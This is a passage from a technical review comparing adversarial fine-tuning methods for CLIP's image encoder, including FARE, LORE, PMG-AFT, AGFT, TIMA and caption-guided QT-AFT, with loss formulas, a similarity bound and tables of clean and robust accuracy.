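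All of this is consistent with the 31-point gain. Training against ImageNet's class names made CLIP more robust on 15 other datasets, so the names evidently constrain the encoder to some extent beyond ImageNet. The objection is that they constrain it only loosely, and that ordinary accuracy falls as a result.

### The second objection: the length of the embedding is free

An embedding has a direction and a length, and cosine similarity depends only on the direction. For any positive number a,

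cos(a · φ(x), ψ(t)) = cos(φ(x), ψ(t))

TeCoA's loss depends on the image embedding only through cosine similarities, so fine-tuning could rescale each image's embedding by a different factor without changing the loss. This doesn't matter for zero-shot classification, which uses the same cosine similarities. But Schlarmann and colleagues point out that vision-language assistants use the embedding without normalizing its length. An assistant built around the original CLIP could then receive embeddings with lengths that never occurred in its training, even when the encoder classifies every image as before.

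To see the effect in two dimensions, let the text embedding for "cat" be (1, 0) and the one for "dog" be (0, 1), and let the original encoder map a photograph to (3, 4). The assistant's connector is a small network that passes the image embedding to the language model. Suppose one of its units takes an embedding (a, b) and outputs 2a − b − 1, or 0 if that is negative.

| Image embedding | Length | Similarity with "cat" | Similarity with "dog" | Output of the connector unit |
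|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Twice as long: (6, 8) | 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Half as long: (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

CLIP classifies the photograph as a dog with the same probability in all three rows, so TeCoA's loss is identical. But the connector's output triples in the second row and falls to zero in the third. A real connector has thousands of such units, and the language model that receives their outputs was trained on their usual values.

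If every embedding became twice as long, halving them all would correct this, but no single correction works when the factor differs from image to image. Schlarmann and colleagues say that retraining the part of the assistant that connects vision and language could solve this problem, though they see no easy solution to the first problem. But retraining each assistant would lose much of the convenience of repairing one shared encoder. Mao and Yang had themselves called CLIP a single point of failure for assistants such as LLaVA, and argued for securing its vision encoder for that reason.

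The argument proves only that embedding lengths may drift during fine-tuning. The loss doesn't directly push embeddings to be longer or shorter, because its gradient with respect to an embedding is always perpendicular to that embedding. Any change in length is a side effect of weight updates that change the embedding's direction. Length is likely to change this way because the same weights determine both, but we can't work out from the formula by how much.

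LLaVA reads the patch vectors, but TeCoA's loss applies to the single embedding of the whole image. The loss therefore constrains the length and direction of the patch vectors only through the weights they share with that embedding. An assistant may well work worse with a TeCoA encoder, as Schlarmann and colleagues found, but for LLaVA, the unconstrained length of the image embedding can be at most an indirect cause.

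## Fine-tuning against the original embedding: FARE

FARE meets both objections to TeCoA with a different target for each attacked image: the embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean one.

### The loss

Schlarmann and colleagues presented FARE at the ICML conference in 2024. With φ for the encoder in training and φ₀ for a frozen copy of the original, the loss on an image x is

L(x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

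The bars on the right, without the ∞, stand for ordinary straight-line length (the ℓ2 norm), so the loss is a squared distance between two embeddings. A training step has three parts:

1. Pass a batch of clean images through the frozen encoder and store the embeddings.
2. Use PGD to alter each image so that the new encoder's embedding moves as far as possible from the stored one.
3. Update the new encoder to reduce that distance.

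In the two-dimensional example from the TeCoA section, the original embedding of a dog photograph is (3, 4), "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1). If an attack moves the photograph's embedding to (5, 2), its similarity is 0.93 with "cat" and only 0.37 with "dog", and the FARE loss is 2² + 2² = 8. The update pulls the embedding back towards (3, 4). An embedding of (6, 8) has the same direction as (3, 4) and therefore the same TeCoA loss, but its FARE loss is 25.

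The procedure uses no labels, because the target comes from the image itself. It uses no text either, because an encoder that reproduces the original embedding also reproduces its similarity to every possible text. Any collection of images would work for training, and Schlarmann and colleagues chose ImageNet only to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair.

The frozen copy is essential. If the loss compared the attacked image with the new encoder's own embedding of the clean image, the encoder could reach a loss of zero by giving every image the same vector. The attacker is free to leave the image unchanged, so the distance on the clean image can never exceed the loss, and clean images need no separate term. At the start of training the two encoders are identical, so the distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean image. PGD therefore has to begin from a random point nearby, or it would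 never move.

Because the loss needs only an embedding, it also works outside CLIP's vision encoder. *LORE* applies it to DINOv2, a family of vision encoders trained without text. With a fixed classification layer on top, a mid-sized DINOv2 model fine-tuned with FARE at 4/255 correctly classified 78.3% of clean ImageNet images and 44.0% of images attacked at the same radius. *Robustness in Both Domains* uses a similar loss for CLIP's text encoder.

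### A bound on the change in similarity

A theorem by Schlarmann and colleagues connects the distance between embeddings to zero-shot classification. For one clean image, let u be the original embedding, v the fine-tuned embedding and w the embedding of any text. Then

|cos(v, w) − cos(u, w)| ≤ 2‖v − u‖ / max(‖u‖, ‖v‖)

So if fine-tuning moves an image's embedding only a short distance relative to the embedding's length, the image's similarity with every text stays about the same. The proof takes three steps.

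First, the cosine is the inner product of two vectors scaled to length 1, so the change on the left is the inner product of w/‖w‖ with v/‖v‖ − u/‖u‖. Because w/‖w‖ has length 1, this inner product is at most ‖v/‖v‖ − u/‖u‖‖, which does not depend on the text.

Second, add and subtract v/‖u‖ inside that expression. By the triangle inequality, its length is at most

|‖u‖ − ‖v‖| / ‖u‖ + ‖v − u‖ / ‖u‖

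where the first part comes from the difference in length between the two embeddings.

Third, the lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between them. The first part is therefore no larger than the second, and the total is at most 2‖v − u‖/‖u‖. Swapping u and v gives the same bound with ‖v‖ in the denominator, and the theorem uses the smaller of the two bounds.

Suppose fine-tuning moves the clean embedding of the dog photograph from (3, 4) to (3.4, 3.7). The two embeddings are 0.5 apart and the longer one has length 5.02, so no similarity can change by more than 0.20. The similarity with "cat" rises from 0.60 to 0.68, and the similarity with "dog" falls from 0.80 to 0.74. Both changes are well below the bound, and CLIP still classifies the photograph as a dog.

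The theorem covers only clean images, but its proof works for any two vectors. Replacing v with φ(z) gives a bound on the change under attack in terms of the distance that FARE minimizes. This bound does not certify robustness, because PGD may miss the worst altered image. Training also lowers the average loss over many images, and the loss on individual images can be much higher. For example, the average squared distance can be 33 when a tenth of the images are at 300 and the rest are close to zero. The theorem also doesn't limit the distance on images unlike those in ImageNet.

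### The recipe and the choice of distance

The main runs used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| Images | ImageNet training set at 224 by 224 pixels, without labels |
| Duration | 2 epochs in batches of 128, or about 20,000 updates |
| Attack | PGD with 10 steps of 1/255 |
| Perturbation radius | 2/255 or 4/255, in separate runs |
| Learning rate | Rises to 0.00001 over the first 7% of updates, then falls along a cosine curve |
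| Optimizer | AdamW with weight decay of 0.0001 |
| Output used in the loss | Class token only |

In their search on ViT-B/32, Schlarmann and colleagues chose the learning rate that kept more clean accuracy on unseen datasets. Weight decay made almost no difference.

The FARE paper gives two reasons for using the squared ℓ2 distance. For vectors of length 1, it equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which CLIP uses to classify. For other vectors, it also penalizes a change in length. To show how much the choice matters, the paper includes a second ViT-B/32 encoder trained with the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates). Both runs used a radius of 4/255.

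| Accuracy (%) | Squared ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 51.1 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet, attacked at 2/255 | 29.6 | 30.1 |
| ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | 14.8 | 15.1 |
| 13 zero-shot datasets, clean | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| 13 zero-shot datasets, attacked at 2/255 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| 13 zero-shot datasets, attacked at 4/255 | 21.9 | 21.9 |

The ℓ1 run is never worse, but its largest advantage is half a point, and the robust figures come from 1,000 images per dataset. Evidently, the method depends on targeting the original embedding, and the choice among these distances hardly matters.

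### How far the embeddings move

Schlarmann and colleagues also measured the distances directly on 500 ImageNet validation images. The clean loss is the squared distance between an unaltered image's new and original embeddings. The adversarial loss is the largest squared distance that a 100-step attack at 4/255 produced.

| Encoder | Average clean loss | Average adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
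| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's embedding of an unattacked photograph is further from the original embedding than either FARE encoder's embedding is under attack. This supports the previously theoretical argument that TeCoA's loss leaves the embedding free to drift. It also fits the finding that assistants such as LLaVA work better with FARE encoders than with TeCoA encoders. However, the table doesn't separate changes in the embedding's direction from changes in its length, and changes in length don't harm zero-shot classification.

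Training at the larger radius makes FARE's embeddings change less under attack, but it also moves the clean embeddings further from CLIP's originals. A FARE encoder is therefore only an approximate drop-in replacement for CLIP, and the approximation gets worse as the radius grows.

These distances are too large for the theorem to be of much practical use. The bound depends on the length of CLIP's embeddings, which can be estimated roughly. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, attacks that push an image's embedding away from the original reduced its cosine similarity with the clean embedding to 0.27. If attacked and clean embeddings have about the same length, a squared distance of 903.8 then implies a length of about 25. An average clean loss of 32.7 is a distance of 5.7, so the theorem would allow similarities to change by up to 0.46, much more than the gap of 0.05 that decided the classification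 in the cat example from the background section.

Actual changes in similarity are probably much smaller than the bound, which assumes that the text points in exactly the direction in which the embedding moved. In ViT-L/14's 768-dimensional embedding space, the same movement would change the similarity to a text in an unrelated direction by only about 0.01. That may be why FARE encoders classify clean images well even though the theorem can't guarantee it.

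### Is the original embedding a good target?

The main worry about FARE is that an encoder trained to imitate CLIP's original embedding might inherit its vulnerability to attack. Pixel changes of 4/255 can completely change that embedding, so it must depend partly on details that an attacker can easily alter.

FARE imitates CLIP only on clean images, though, so matching CLIP on the training images doesn't have to conflict with robustness there. Two different photographs almost always differ by more than 8/255 at some pixel, so the regions an attacker can reach around them don't overlap. An encoder could in principle give every image in a region the vector CLIP gives the original photograph, which would make it both perfectly faithful to CLIP on the training images and perfectly robust around them.

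New images are harder. If part of CLIP's embedding depends on a faint texture that an attacker can erase within the radius, no encoder can recover that part from the attacked image. Under a squared-distance loss, the encoder's best output is an average over the possible values, and since it can't distinguish attacked images from clean ones, the clean embedding shifts too. This would explain why FARE's clean loss stays above zero and is higher at 4/255 than at 2/255, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

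CLIP's narrow margins are a more concrete problem. If the original similarities are 0.27 for "cat" and 0.22 for "dog", a perfect FARE encoder reproduces the 0.05 gap. TeCoA can widen the gap because its loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but FARE's loss doesn't reward a wider gap. FARE also reproduces CLIP's mistakes. The original ViT-L/14 classifies 74.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, and an encoder that matched it exactly could do no better, with or without an attack. TeCoA trained at 2/255 reached 80.2% because it learned from the labels.

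If narrow margins matter, FARE should hold up within its training radius and then fail quickly. The averages over 13 zero-shot datasets look like that:

| Encoder, training radius | Robust accuracy at 2/255 (%) | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

At the radius used in training, the methods are within about half a point of each other, but beyond it, FARE trained at 2/255 falls 6.5 points behind TeCoA. The pattern was the same for ViT-B/32 encoders trained at 1/255. FARE scored 38.0% and TeCoA 38.2% at that radius, but 2.9% and 9.6% at 4/255. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, also remark on FARE's rapid decline, but their ViT-L/14 figures for both methods are identical to those of Schlarmann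 and colleagues, so they don't count as a second measurement.

So fidelity to CLIP doesn't seem to reduce robustness to unseen datasets at the radius used in training, but it leaves little margin against stronger attacks. The distance table is consistent with this. TeCoA trained at 2/255 has about three times FARE's adversarial loss but is still more accurate than FARE under attacks at 4/255, so staying close to the original embedding is evidently not the only way to be robust.

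The choice of original model may also matter. *LORE* reports that DINOv2 can become much more robust than CLIP with the same data and radius, and lists dependence on a good pretrained model as a limitation of its method. Some embeddings may be easier to stabilize. But the DINOv2 encoders used a classification layer instead of text prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embeddings.

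### Putting a limit on the clean distance: LORE

*LORE* makes the most direct criticism of FARE's loss. It reports that clean accuracy drops sharply early in training, especially at radii of 8/255 and 10/255, and that CLIP may permanently lose some of what it had learned. FARE has no separate control over the clean distance, so training can make updates that greatly reduce the loss on attacked images but damage the clean embeddings.

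The obvious repair is to add λ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² to the loss, with a fixed weight λ. *LORE* tried a range of weights on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and found a poor trade-off, in which any gain in robustness came with a large loss of clean accuracy. Its own method minimizes FARE's loss under a limit for each image:

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖φ₀(x)‖²

Here ρ sets how far a clean embedding may move relative to its length. To enforce the limit, a small second network takes the original embedding as input and outputs a separate weight λ(x) for each image. Training raises the weight where the clean embedding has moved too far and lowers it where the embedding is within the limit. A single shared weight would limit only the average distance. In *LORE*'s comparison, a shared weight gave clean accuracy similar to that of separate weights, but lower robust accuracy.

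Substituting the limit for the distance in the earlier theorem gives a bound of 2√ρ on the change in cosine similarity. At ρ = 0.1, the most common setting in *LORE*, the bound is 0.63, which is again far too weak to protect a gap of 0.05. It also applies to an image only if training met the limit for that image.

The results bear on whether fidelity costs robustness. For ViT-B/32 encoders trained at 4/255, the averages over the same 13 zero-shot datasets were:

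| Run | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 2/255 (%) | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, as run in *LORE* | 44.7 | 30.1 | 18.2 |
| LORE | 50.2 | 35.0 | 22.5 |
| FARE, as run by Schlarmann and colleagues | 48.6 | 33.7 | 21.9 |

Compared with *LORE*'s own FARE run, the limit improves all three figures by four to six points. But that run is clearly weaker than the one by Schlarmann and colleagues, and LORE improves on theirs by only 0.6 to 1.6 points. Both papers used the same two parts of AutoAttack and report almost the same clean accuracy for the original CLIP on these datasets, so the gap between the two FARE runs probably comes from the training.

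Batch size is a likely cause. *LORE* lists 448 images per GPU and eight GPUs. If a run used all eight, its batches were 28 times as large as in the original recipe, and FARE would have made only 1/28 as many updates per epoch at the same learning rate. The larger batches would have affected LORE less, because it updates the encoder five times on each batch. *LORE* instead credits the limit with steering training away from poor solutions, and both explanations could be partly right. A fair test would give FARE as many updates as LORE.

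LORE's advantage is much larger at radii that Schlarmann and colleagues didn't try. On the 100-class subset with ViT-B/16 at 8/255, clean accuracy was 26.5% for FARE and 70.5% for LORE. Anyone who needs protection at such radii has a good reason to control the clean distance, although batch size could also be affecting this comparison.

*LORE* also varied ρ across ten encoders. Looser limits gave more robustness and less clean accuracy, so staying close to CLIP still reduces robustness. In theory, the limit can't lower the minimum FARE loss, since it only rules out some encoders. Yet LORE can match or beat FARE on both clean and robust accuracy, which suggests that ordinary FARE training doesn't reach the best available trade-off.

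### Attacks that ignore the class names

Another criticism is that FARE trains the encoder partly to resist changes that matter little for classification. FARE's attacks move the embedding as far as possible in any direction, whereas TeCoA's move it towards a wrong class name. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* compared the two on 10,000 ImageNet images. FARE's attacks reduced the similarity with the clean image to 0.27, while TeCoA's reduced it only to 0.60. But TeCoA's attacks reduced the similarity with the right class name more, from 0.285 to 0.120, compared with 0.170 for FARE's. Learning to resist the less relevant changes is wasteful for a classifier, but may be useful for an assistant that has to describe the whole picture.

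Nguyen and colleagues trained a FARE-type encoder alongside a TeCoA-type one, adding a loss term that pulls the FARE-type encoder's similarities with the class names, on clean images, towards those of the TeCoA-type encoder. They also began each attack with steps designed to disturb both encoders. At a radius of 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 33.3% for ordinary FARE to 37.6% on ImageNet, and from 32.4% to 33.3% on the 13 zero-shot datasets. Clean accuracy on the zero-shot datasets rose from 61.1% to 61.4%. Most of the benefit was on ImageNet, whose class names were used in the loss.

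## Combined objectives, richer text and different training data

TeCoA learns from class names, while FARE learns from the original CLIP's embeddings. Several later recipes combine class names with guidance from the original model. Others change the text by moving the class names apart or replacing them with full captions, and at least one changes the training images.

In the formulas below, p(x) stands for the class probabilities that the encoder in training gives an image x, and p₀(x) for those of the frozen original CLIP. As before, z is the attacked copy of x. Some of the losses compare two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

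KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

which is zero when the two sets are equal and positive otherwise.

### Adding the original model to the loss: PMG-AFT

The case for PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning) starts from a measurement of weights. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* tracked how far fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes, moved the encoder's weights from CLIP's. TeCoA moved them farther than ordinary fine-tuning did. Clean accuracy, averaged over 16 datasets, fell from 60.0% to 54.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 47.0% after TeCoA. That pattern is consistent with drift causing the loss, although two runs can't prove it. The remedy constrains the encoder's outputs, not its weights:

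L = −log p_y(z) + KL(p(z) ‖ p₀(z)) + KL(p(z) ‖ p(x))

The first term is TeCoA's loss for the correct class y. The second compares the new encoder's output on the attacked image with the original CLIP's output on the same attacked image. The third compares the new encoder's outputs on the attacked and clean images. PGD tries to increase only the first term, while the training update reduces all three with equal weight.

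The second term is a strange choice, because the original CLIP is easy to fool. If an attack makes CLIP see the cat photograph as a dog, the first term pulls the encoder towards "cat" and the second pulls it back towards "dog". The conflict should ease as the two encoders grow apart, since attacks made for one network often work less well on another. Early in training, though, the second term probably acts mostly as a brake. The ablation fits that reading:

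| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA's term alone | 47.0 | 27.0 |
| With the original CLIP's answer | 58.3 | 28.4 |
| With the clean-image answer as well | 55.7 | 32.0 |

Using the original model restored most of the lost clean accuracy but added only 1.5 points of robustness. Most of the gain in robustness came from the third term, which doesn't use the original model.

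When PMG-AFT compared embeddings by ℓ2 distance instead of comparing probabilities, its robust accuracy fell to 22.9%, below TeCoA's. FARE's target is the original model's embedding of the clean image, while PMG-AFT's target comes from the attacked image, so this result doesn't contradict FARE's use of ℓ2 distance.

These runs used ViT-B/32 for ten epochs at a radius of 1/255, and the tests used ten-step PGD. The paper describes the training attack as two-step PGD in one place and ten-step PGD in another. Its timings suggest two steps, because a TeCoA epoch took 2.4 times as long as an epoch without attacks, which is the expected ratio for two steps if each takes 0.7 times as long as a training pass.

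The PGD test was fairly weak, since even undefended CLIP scored 17.4%. Under AutoAttack, CLIP fell to 1.7%, TeCoA to 10.3% and PMG-AFT to 17.9%, so PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA grew from 5.0 to 7.6 points.

Four later papers retrained both methods, including Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*. Absolute scores from different papers aren't comparable, but the gap between PMG-AFT and TeCoA within each paper is informative:

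| Source | Fine-tuning images and radius | Test attack | Robust gain over TeCoA (points) | Clean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | +5.0 | +8.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | +4.5 | +0.8 |
| *TIMA* | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | +1.9 | +2.4 |
| Cui and colleagues | ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | +3.2 | +2.3 |
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | +1.8 | −0.2 |

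Every retest reproduced the robust gain but not the large clean gain. Cui and colleagues also trained at 4/255, where PMG-AFT scored 8 points below TeCoA under both PGD and AutoAttack.

### Comparing attention maps: TGA-ZSR

TGA-ZSR (text-guided attention for zero-shot robustness) measures how closely each part of an image matches the class name. Yu and colleagues take the inner product of each patch's vector with the text embedding of the correct class, which gives one number per patch, or a 7 by 7 grid for ViT-B/32. They then enlarge the grid to the size of the image and normalize it to get a map of where the model locates the object, such as a cat.

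In their examples, the original CLIP's map for a clean photograph often highlighted the animal's head. After an attack, the highlighted area moved to another object or the background, or disappeared. Their loss tries to keep it in place. With A for the new encoder's map and A₀ for the original CLIP's,

L = −log p_y(z) + 0.08 ‖A(z) − A₀(x)‖ + 0.05 ‖A(x) − A₀(x)‖

The second term pulls the attacked image's map towards the original map of the clean image, and the third does the same for the new encoder's map of the clean image.

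Yu and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet with two-step PGD at 1/255 and tested it with 100-step PGD. The encoder averaged 42.1% robust accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 32.5% for PMG-AFT and 28.1% for TeCoA. In the ablation, most of the gain came from an unexpected place:

| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-name term alone | 45.0 | 29.5 |
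| With the attacked image's map | 50.0 | 31.7 |
| With the clean image's map as well | 56.5 | 42.0 |

The term that applies only to clean images added 10 points of robustness, while the term that corrects attacked images added about 2. The shift in the maps may therefore be an effect of the attack that doesn't explain why the defence works.

The text seems to matter. When Yu and colleagues replaced the text-guided maps with Grad-CAM, a standard way of computing attention maps from a network's gradients, accuracy was 45.0% on clean images and 29.5% under attack. This is the same as using no maps, though they call it comparable to PMG-AFT.

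AutoAttack removes most of TGA-ZSR's lead. Yu and colleagues lowered the weight of the clean-map term from 0.05 to 0.009 for that test, and the resulting encoder scored 30.9%, against 30.8% for PMG-AFT. They list the small improvement under AutoAttack as a limitation. Cui and colleagues also found the two methods about equal at 1/255, with 39.9% for TGA-ZSR and 40.1% for PMG-AFT. However, TGA-ZSR with the original weights kept its lead under the Carlini–Wagner attack, by 40.5% to 31.1%. That attack also uses gradients, but with a different loss.

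The retests disagree at 4/255. Cui and colleagues measured 19.8% for TGA-ZSR and 5.2% for PMG-AFT under AutoAttack, while *Quality Text, Robust Vision* measured 10.3% for TGA-ZSR and 23.6% for PMG-AFT. In the second comparison, the TGA-ZSR encoder classified only 0.2% of clean satellite images correctly, when guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. That run may have gone wrong, or the method may be very sensitive to its settings.

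### Soft targets from the clean image: AGFT

AGFT (alignment-guided fine-tuning) also learns from the original CLIP's class probabilities, but unlike PMG-AFT it takes them from the clean image. It then drops the label. The target for class k is

qₖ = exp(γs · cos(φ₀(x), ψ(tₖ))) / Σⱼ exp(γs · cos(φ₀(x), ψ(tⱼ)))

and the loss is

L = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ(z)

where p uses the full factor s. PGD raises this loss and the update lowers it. If q gave all its weight to the correct class, the loss would be TeCoA's.

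Cui and colleagues set s to 180 and γ to 0.4, so the target uses a factor of 72 while the new encoder's probabilities use 180. For the cat photograph, with original similarities of 0.27, 0.22 and 0.15, the target is 97.3% "cat", 2.7% "dog" and almost nothing for "truck". The encoder therefore learns that a cat is more like a dog than like a truck, information that TeCoA's label doesn't include.

Cui and colleagues call the use of γ "calibration". They argue that CLIP's probabilities reflect both the relative similarities, which are worth keeping, and a level of confidence that may not suit a robust encoder. The new encoder matches the target exactly when every gap between two similarities is γ times the original gap, so the gap of 0.05 between "cat" and "dog" should shrink to 0.02. In the original CLIP, the best-matching class was on average 0.075 more similar to the image than the average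 class was. In the AGFT encoder, this difference was 0.029, or 0.39 times as large, which is close to γ.

AGFT preserved the relative order of the classes better than TeCoA did. Cui and colleagues compared each encoder's five most likely classes with the original CLIP's five on the clean image, dividing the number of shared classes by the number that appeared in either list. On attacked images, the average overlap was 56% for AGFT and 43% for TeCoA.

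Cui and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet for ten epochs with two-step PGD. Averaged over 15 datasets including ImageNet, and with the same radius for training and testing, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was:

| Radius | TeCoA (%) | PMG-AFT (%) | TGA-ZSR (%) | GLADIATOR (%) | AGFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 25.1 | 30.6 | 30.7 | 28.5 | 33.3 |
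| 4/255 | 13.2 | 5.2 | 19.8 | 13.8 | 21.3 |

GLADIATOR is a 2025 method that adds noise to the embeddings and encourages them to spread over more directions. AGFT led it by 3.1 points under 20-step PGD at 1/255, but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack. AGFT scored 3.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while TeCoA scored only 1.5 lower, so PGD overstates AGFT's advantage. AGFT still led TeCoA by 6 to 8 points under AutoAttack.

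Soft targets account for most of AGFT's improvement over TeCoA. With CLIP's usual scaling factor (s = 100) and no calibration (γ = 1), AGFT reached 45.1% accuracy under PGD and 61.0% on clean images, compared with 38.5% and 56.9% for TeCoA and 46.6% and 61.4% for the final version of AGFT. Softening the targets too far reduces robustness. With s still at 100, lowering γ to 0.2 raised clean accuracy to 63.2% but cut robust accuracy to 33.3%.

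### Moving the class names apart: LAAT and TIMA

The recipes so far use CLIP's text embeddings unchanged. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* argues that these embeddings are too close together for adversarial training. With the ViT-B/32 text encoder, the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, had an average cosine similarity of 0.78. Even random sentences from Wikipedia were about as close.

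If training only rewards similarity with the correct name, an encoder can score well without learning anything about the classes. Text embeddings with an average similarity of 0.78 lie roughly 28 degrees from their common centre, so an encoder that outputs the centre for every image has a similarity of about 0.88 with every name. In the paper's test of this objective, a small network trained on CIFAR-100 was still far less accurate after 200 epochs than one trained with well-separated targets. TeCoA's cross-entropy doesn't reward outputting the centre, because it compares the names with each other, but an attack still has less distance to cover when the names are close.

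The paper's method, LAAT (language-driven, anchor-based adversarial training), spreads the names out before training:

1. Rotate all the text embeddings so that their centre lies at the pole of a sphere.
2. Measure each name's angle from the pole, and find the largest one.
3. Multiply every angle by the factor that turns the largest into 90 degrees, leaving each name's direction around the pole unchanged.
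4. Rotate everything back.

If the outermost name is 40 degrees from the pole, the factor is 2.25. Two names that are each 28 degrees from the pole, in perpendicular directions, move to 63 degrees from it, and their similarity drops from 0.78 to 0.21. The average similarity the paper measured for CIFAR-100 fell to 0.20. New class names go through the same procedure at test time, using the factor computed from the training classes.

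LAAT then trains the image encoder with a cross-entropy loss on the spread-out names minus three times the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings. Omitting the factor s from the cross-entropy keeps the loss high even on images the encoder already classifies well, so training continues to widen the gaps.

The main runs used ImageNet with two-step PGD at 8/255, a much larger radius than usual for CLIP. On ten other datasets attacked at that radius with 20-step PGD, ViT-B/32 averaged 19.9% with LAAT and 1.7% with TeCoA trained at the same radius. The evidence about LAAT's parts is less direct, because it comes from a network of four convolutional layers, tested on small images with five possible classes:

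| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original names, similarity with the correct name only | 41.9 | 27.9 |
| Spread-out names | 47.0 | 32.7 |
| With cross-entropy | 54.0 | 37.7 |
| With the clean–attacked similarity term | 55.6 | 40.1 |

*TIMA* shows that spreading the names, as LAAT does, disturbs the original relations between classes, such as cats with dogs and cars with trucks. In *TIMA*'s comparison on TinyImageNet, LAAT averaged 47.8% clean accuracy over 14 datasets, 6 points lower than TeCoA.

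TIMA (text-image mutual awareness) learns new text embeddings instead. One loss term sums 1/(1 + d²) over all pairs of class names, where d is the distance between their embeddings, so it falls as the embeddings move apart. Another uses a KL divergence to penalize differences between the original image encoder's predictions on clean images with the new text embeddings and its predictions with the original ones. Classification with LAAT or TIMA therefore requires changing the text side of CLIP as well as the image encoder.

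TIMA also makes the image encoder's task harder during training by requiring a margin. When the original CLIP considers a wrong class plausible for the clean image, the loss asks the correct class to lead it by

m · (1 − cos(ψ(t_y), ψ(tₖ)))

and by the full m otherwise. With m = 0.1, a wrong name that has a similarity of 0.9 with the correct one needs a gap of only 0.01, and one with a similarity of 0.6 needs 0.04. The paper describes this as demanding more separation between similar classes, but the formula demands less. The formula fits the paper's own measurements better. Under strong attacks on a TeCoA encoder, wrong classes that were less similar to the correct one won by more, so they are the ones that call for a larger margin.

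*TIMA* fine-tuned every method in its comparison at 1/255 and tested at 1/255 and 8/255. The averages over 14 datasets, including TinyImageNet, were:

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked at 1/255 (%) | Attacked at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 67.8 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| TeCoA | 53.8 | 28.0 | 8.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 56.2 | 29.9 | 5.4 |
| LAAT | 47.8 | 26.1 | 11.7 |
| TIMA | 59.3 | 32.7 | 21.7 |

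The attack seems too weak to support the result at 8/255, which would be remarkable for an encoder trained at 1/255. Making the radius eight times larger lowered the undefended CLIP's accuracy by less than 2 points. On STL-10, the undefended CLIP still scored 31.4% at 8/255, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues reduced a larger CLIP to 0.0% on the same dataset at 2/255. The gain of 4.7 points over TeCoA at 1/255 is more believable.

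### Captions instead of class names: QT-AFT and SAFT

A photograph usually contains more than its class name tells. QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning), the recipe in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, uses a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to describe each ImageNet picture in about 50 words, close to the most that CLIP's text encoder can take. It then adds these captions to FARE's loss. For a batch of N images with captions tᵢ, the loss is the sum over the images of

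‖φ(zᵢ) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖² − λ log [ exp(s · cos(φ(zᵢ), ψ(tᵢ))) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(φ(zᵢ), ψ(tⱼ))) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking an image's own caption from those in the batch. A batch of 128 has 128 candidate captions, compared with TeCoA's 1,000 class names, but the captions change with every batch and mention backgrounds, colours and positions. The attack raises both terms together, with λ = 10.

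This changes what the attacks damage. The average cosine similarity between an image and its caption was 0.313 on clean ImageNet pictures, and it fell to 0.203 under TeCoA's attacks, 0.157 under FARE's and 0.091 under QT-AFT's.

The main experiment fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for two epochs with ten-step PGD at 4/255 and tested it with AutoAttack at the same radius. Averaged over 16 zero-shot datasets, the results for different texts were:

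| Text added to FARE's loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (FARE) | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Class names | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| Captions from a 2-billion-parameter model | 50.9 | 24.7 |
| Captions from the 8-billion-parameter model | 51.6 | 25.8 |
| The same captions, nouns only | 51.1 | 25.6 |
| The same captions without adjectives and adverbs | 51.1 | 24.3 |
| The same captions without nouns | 49.9 | 23.2 |
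| The same captions with the words shuffled | 49.9 | 24.0 |

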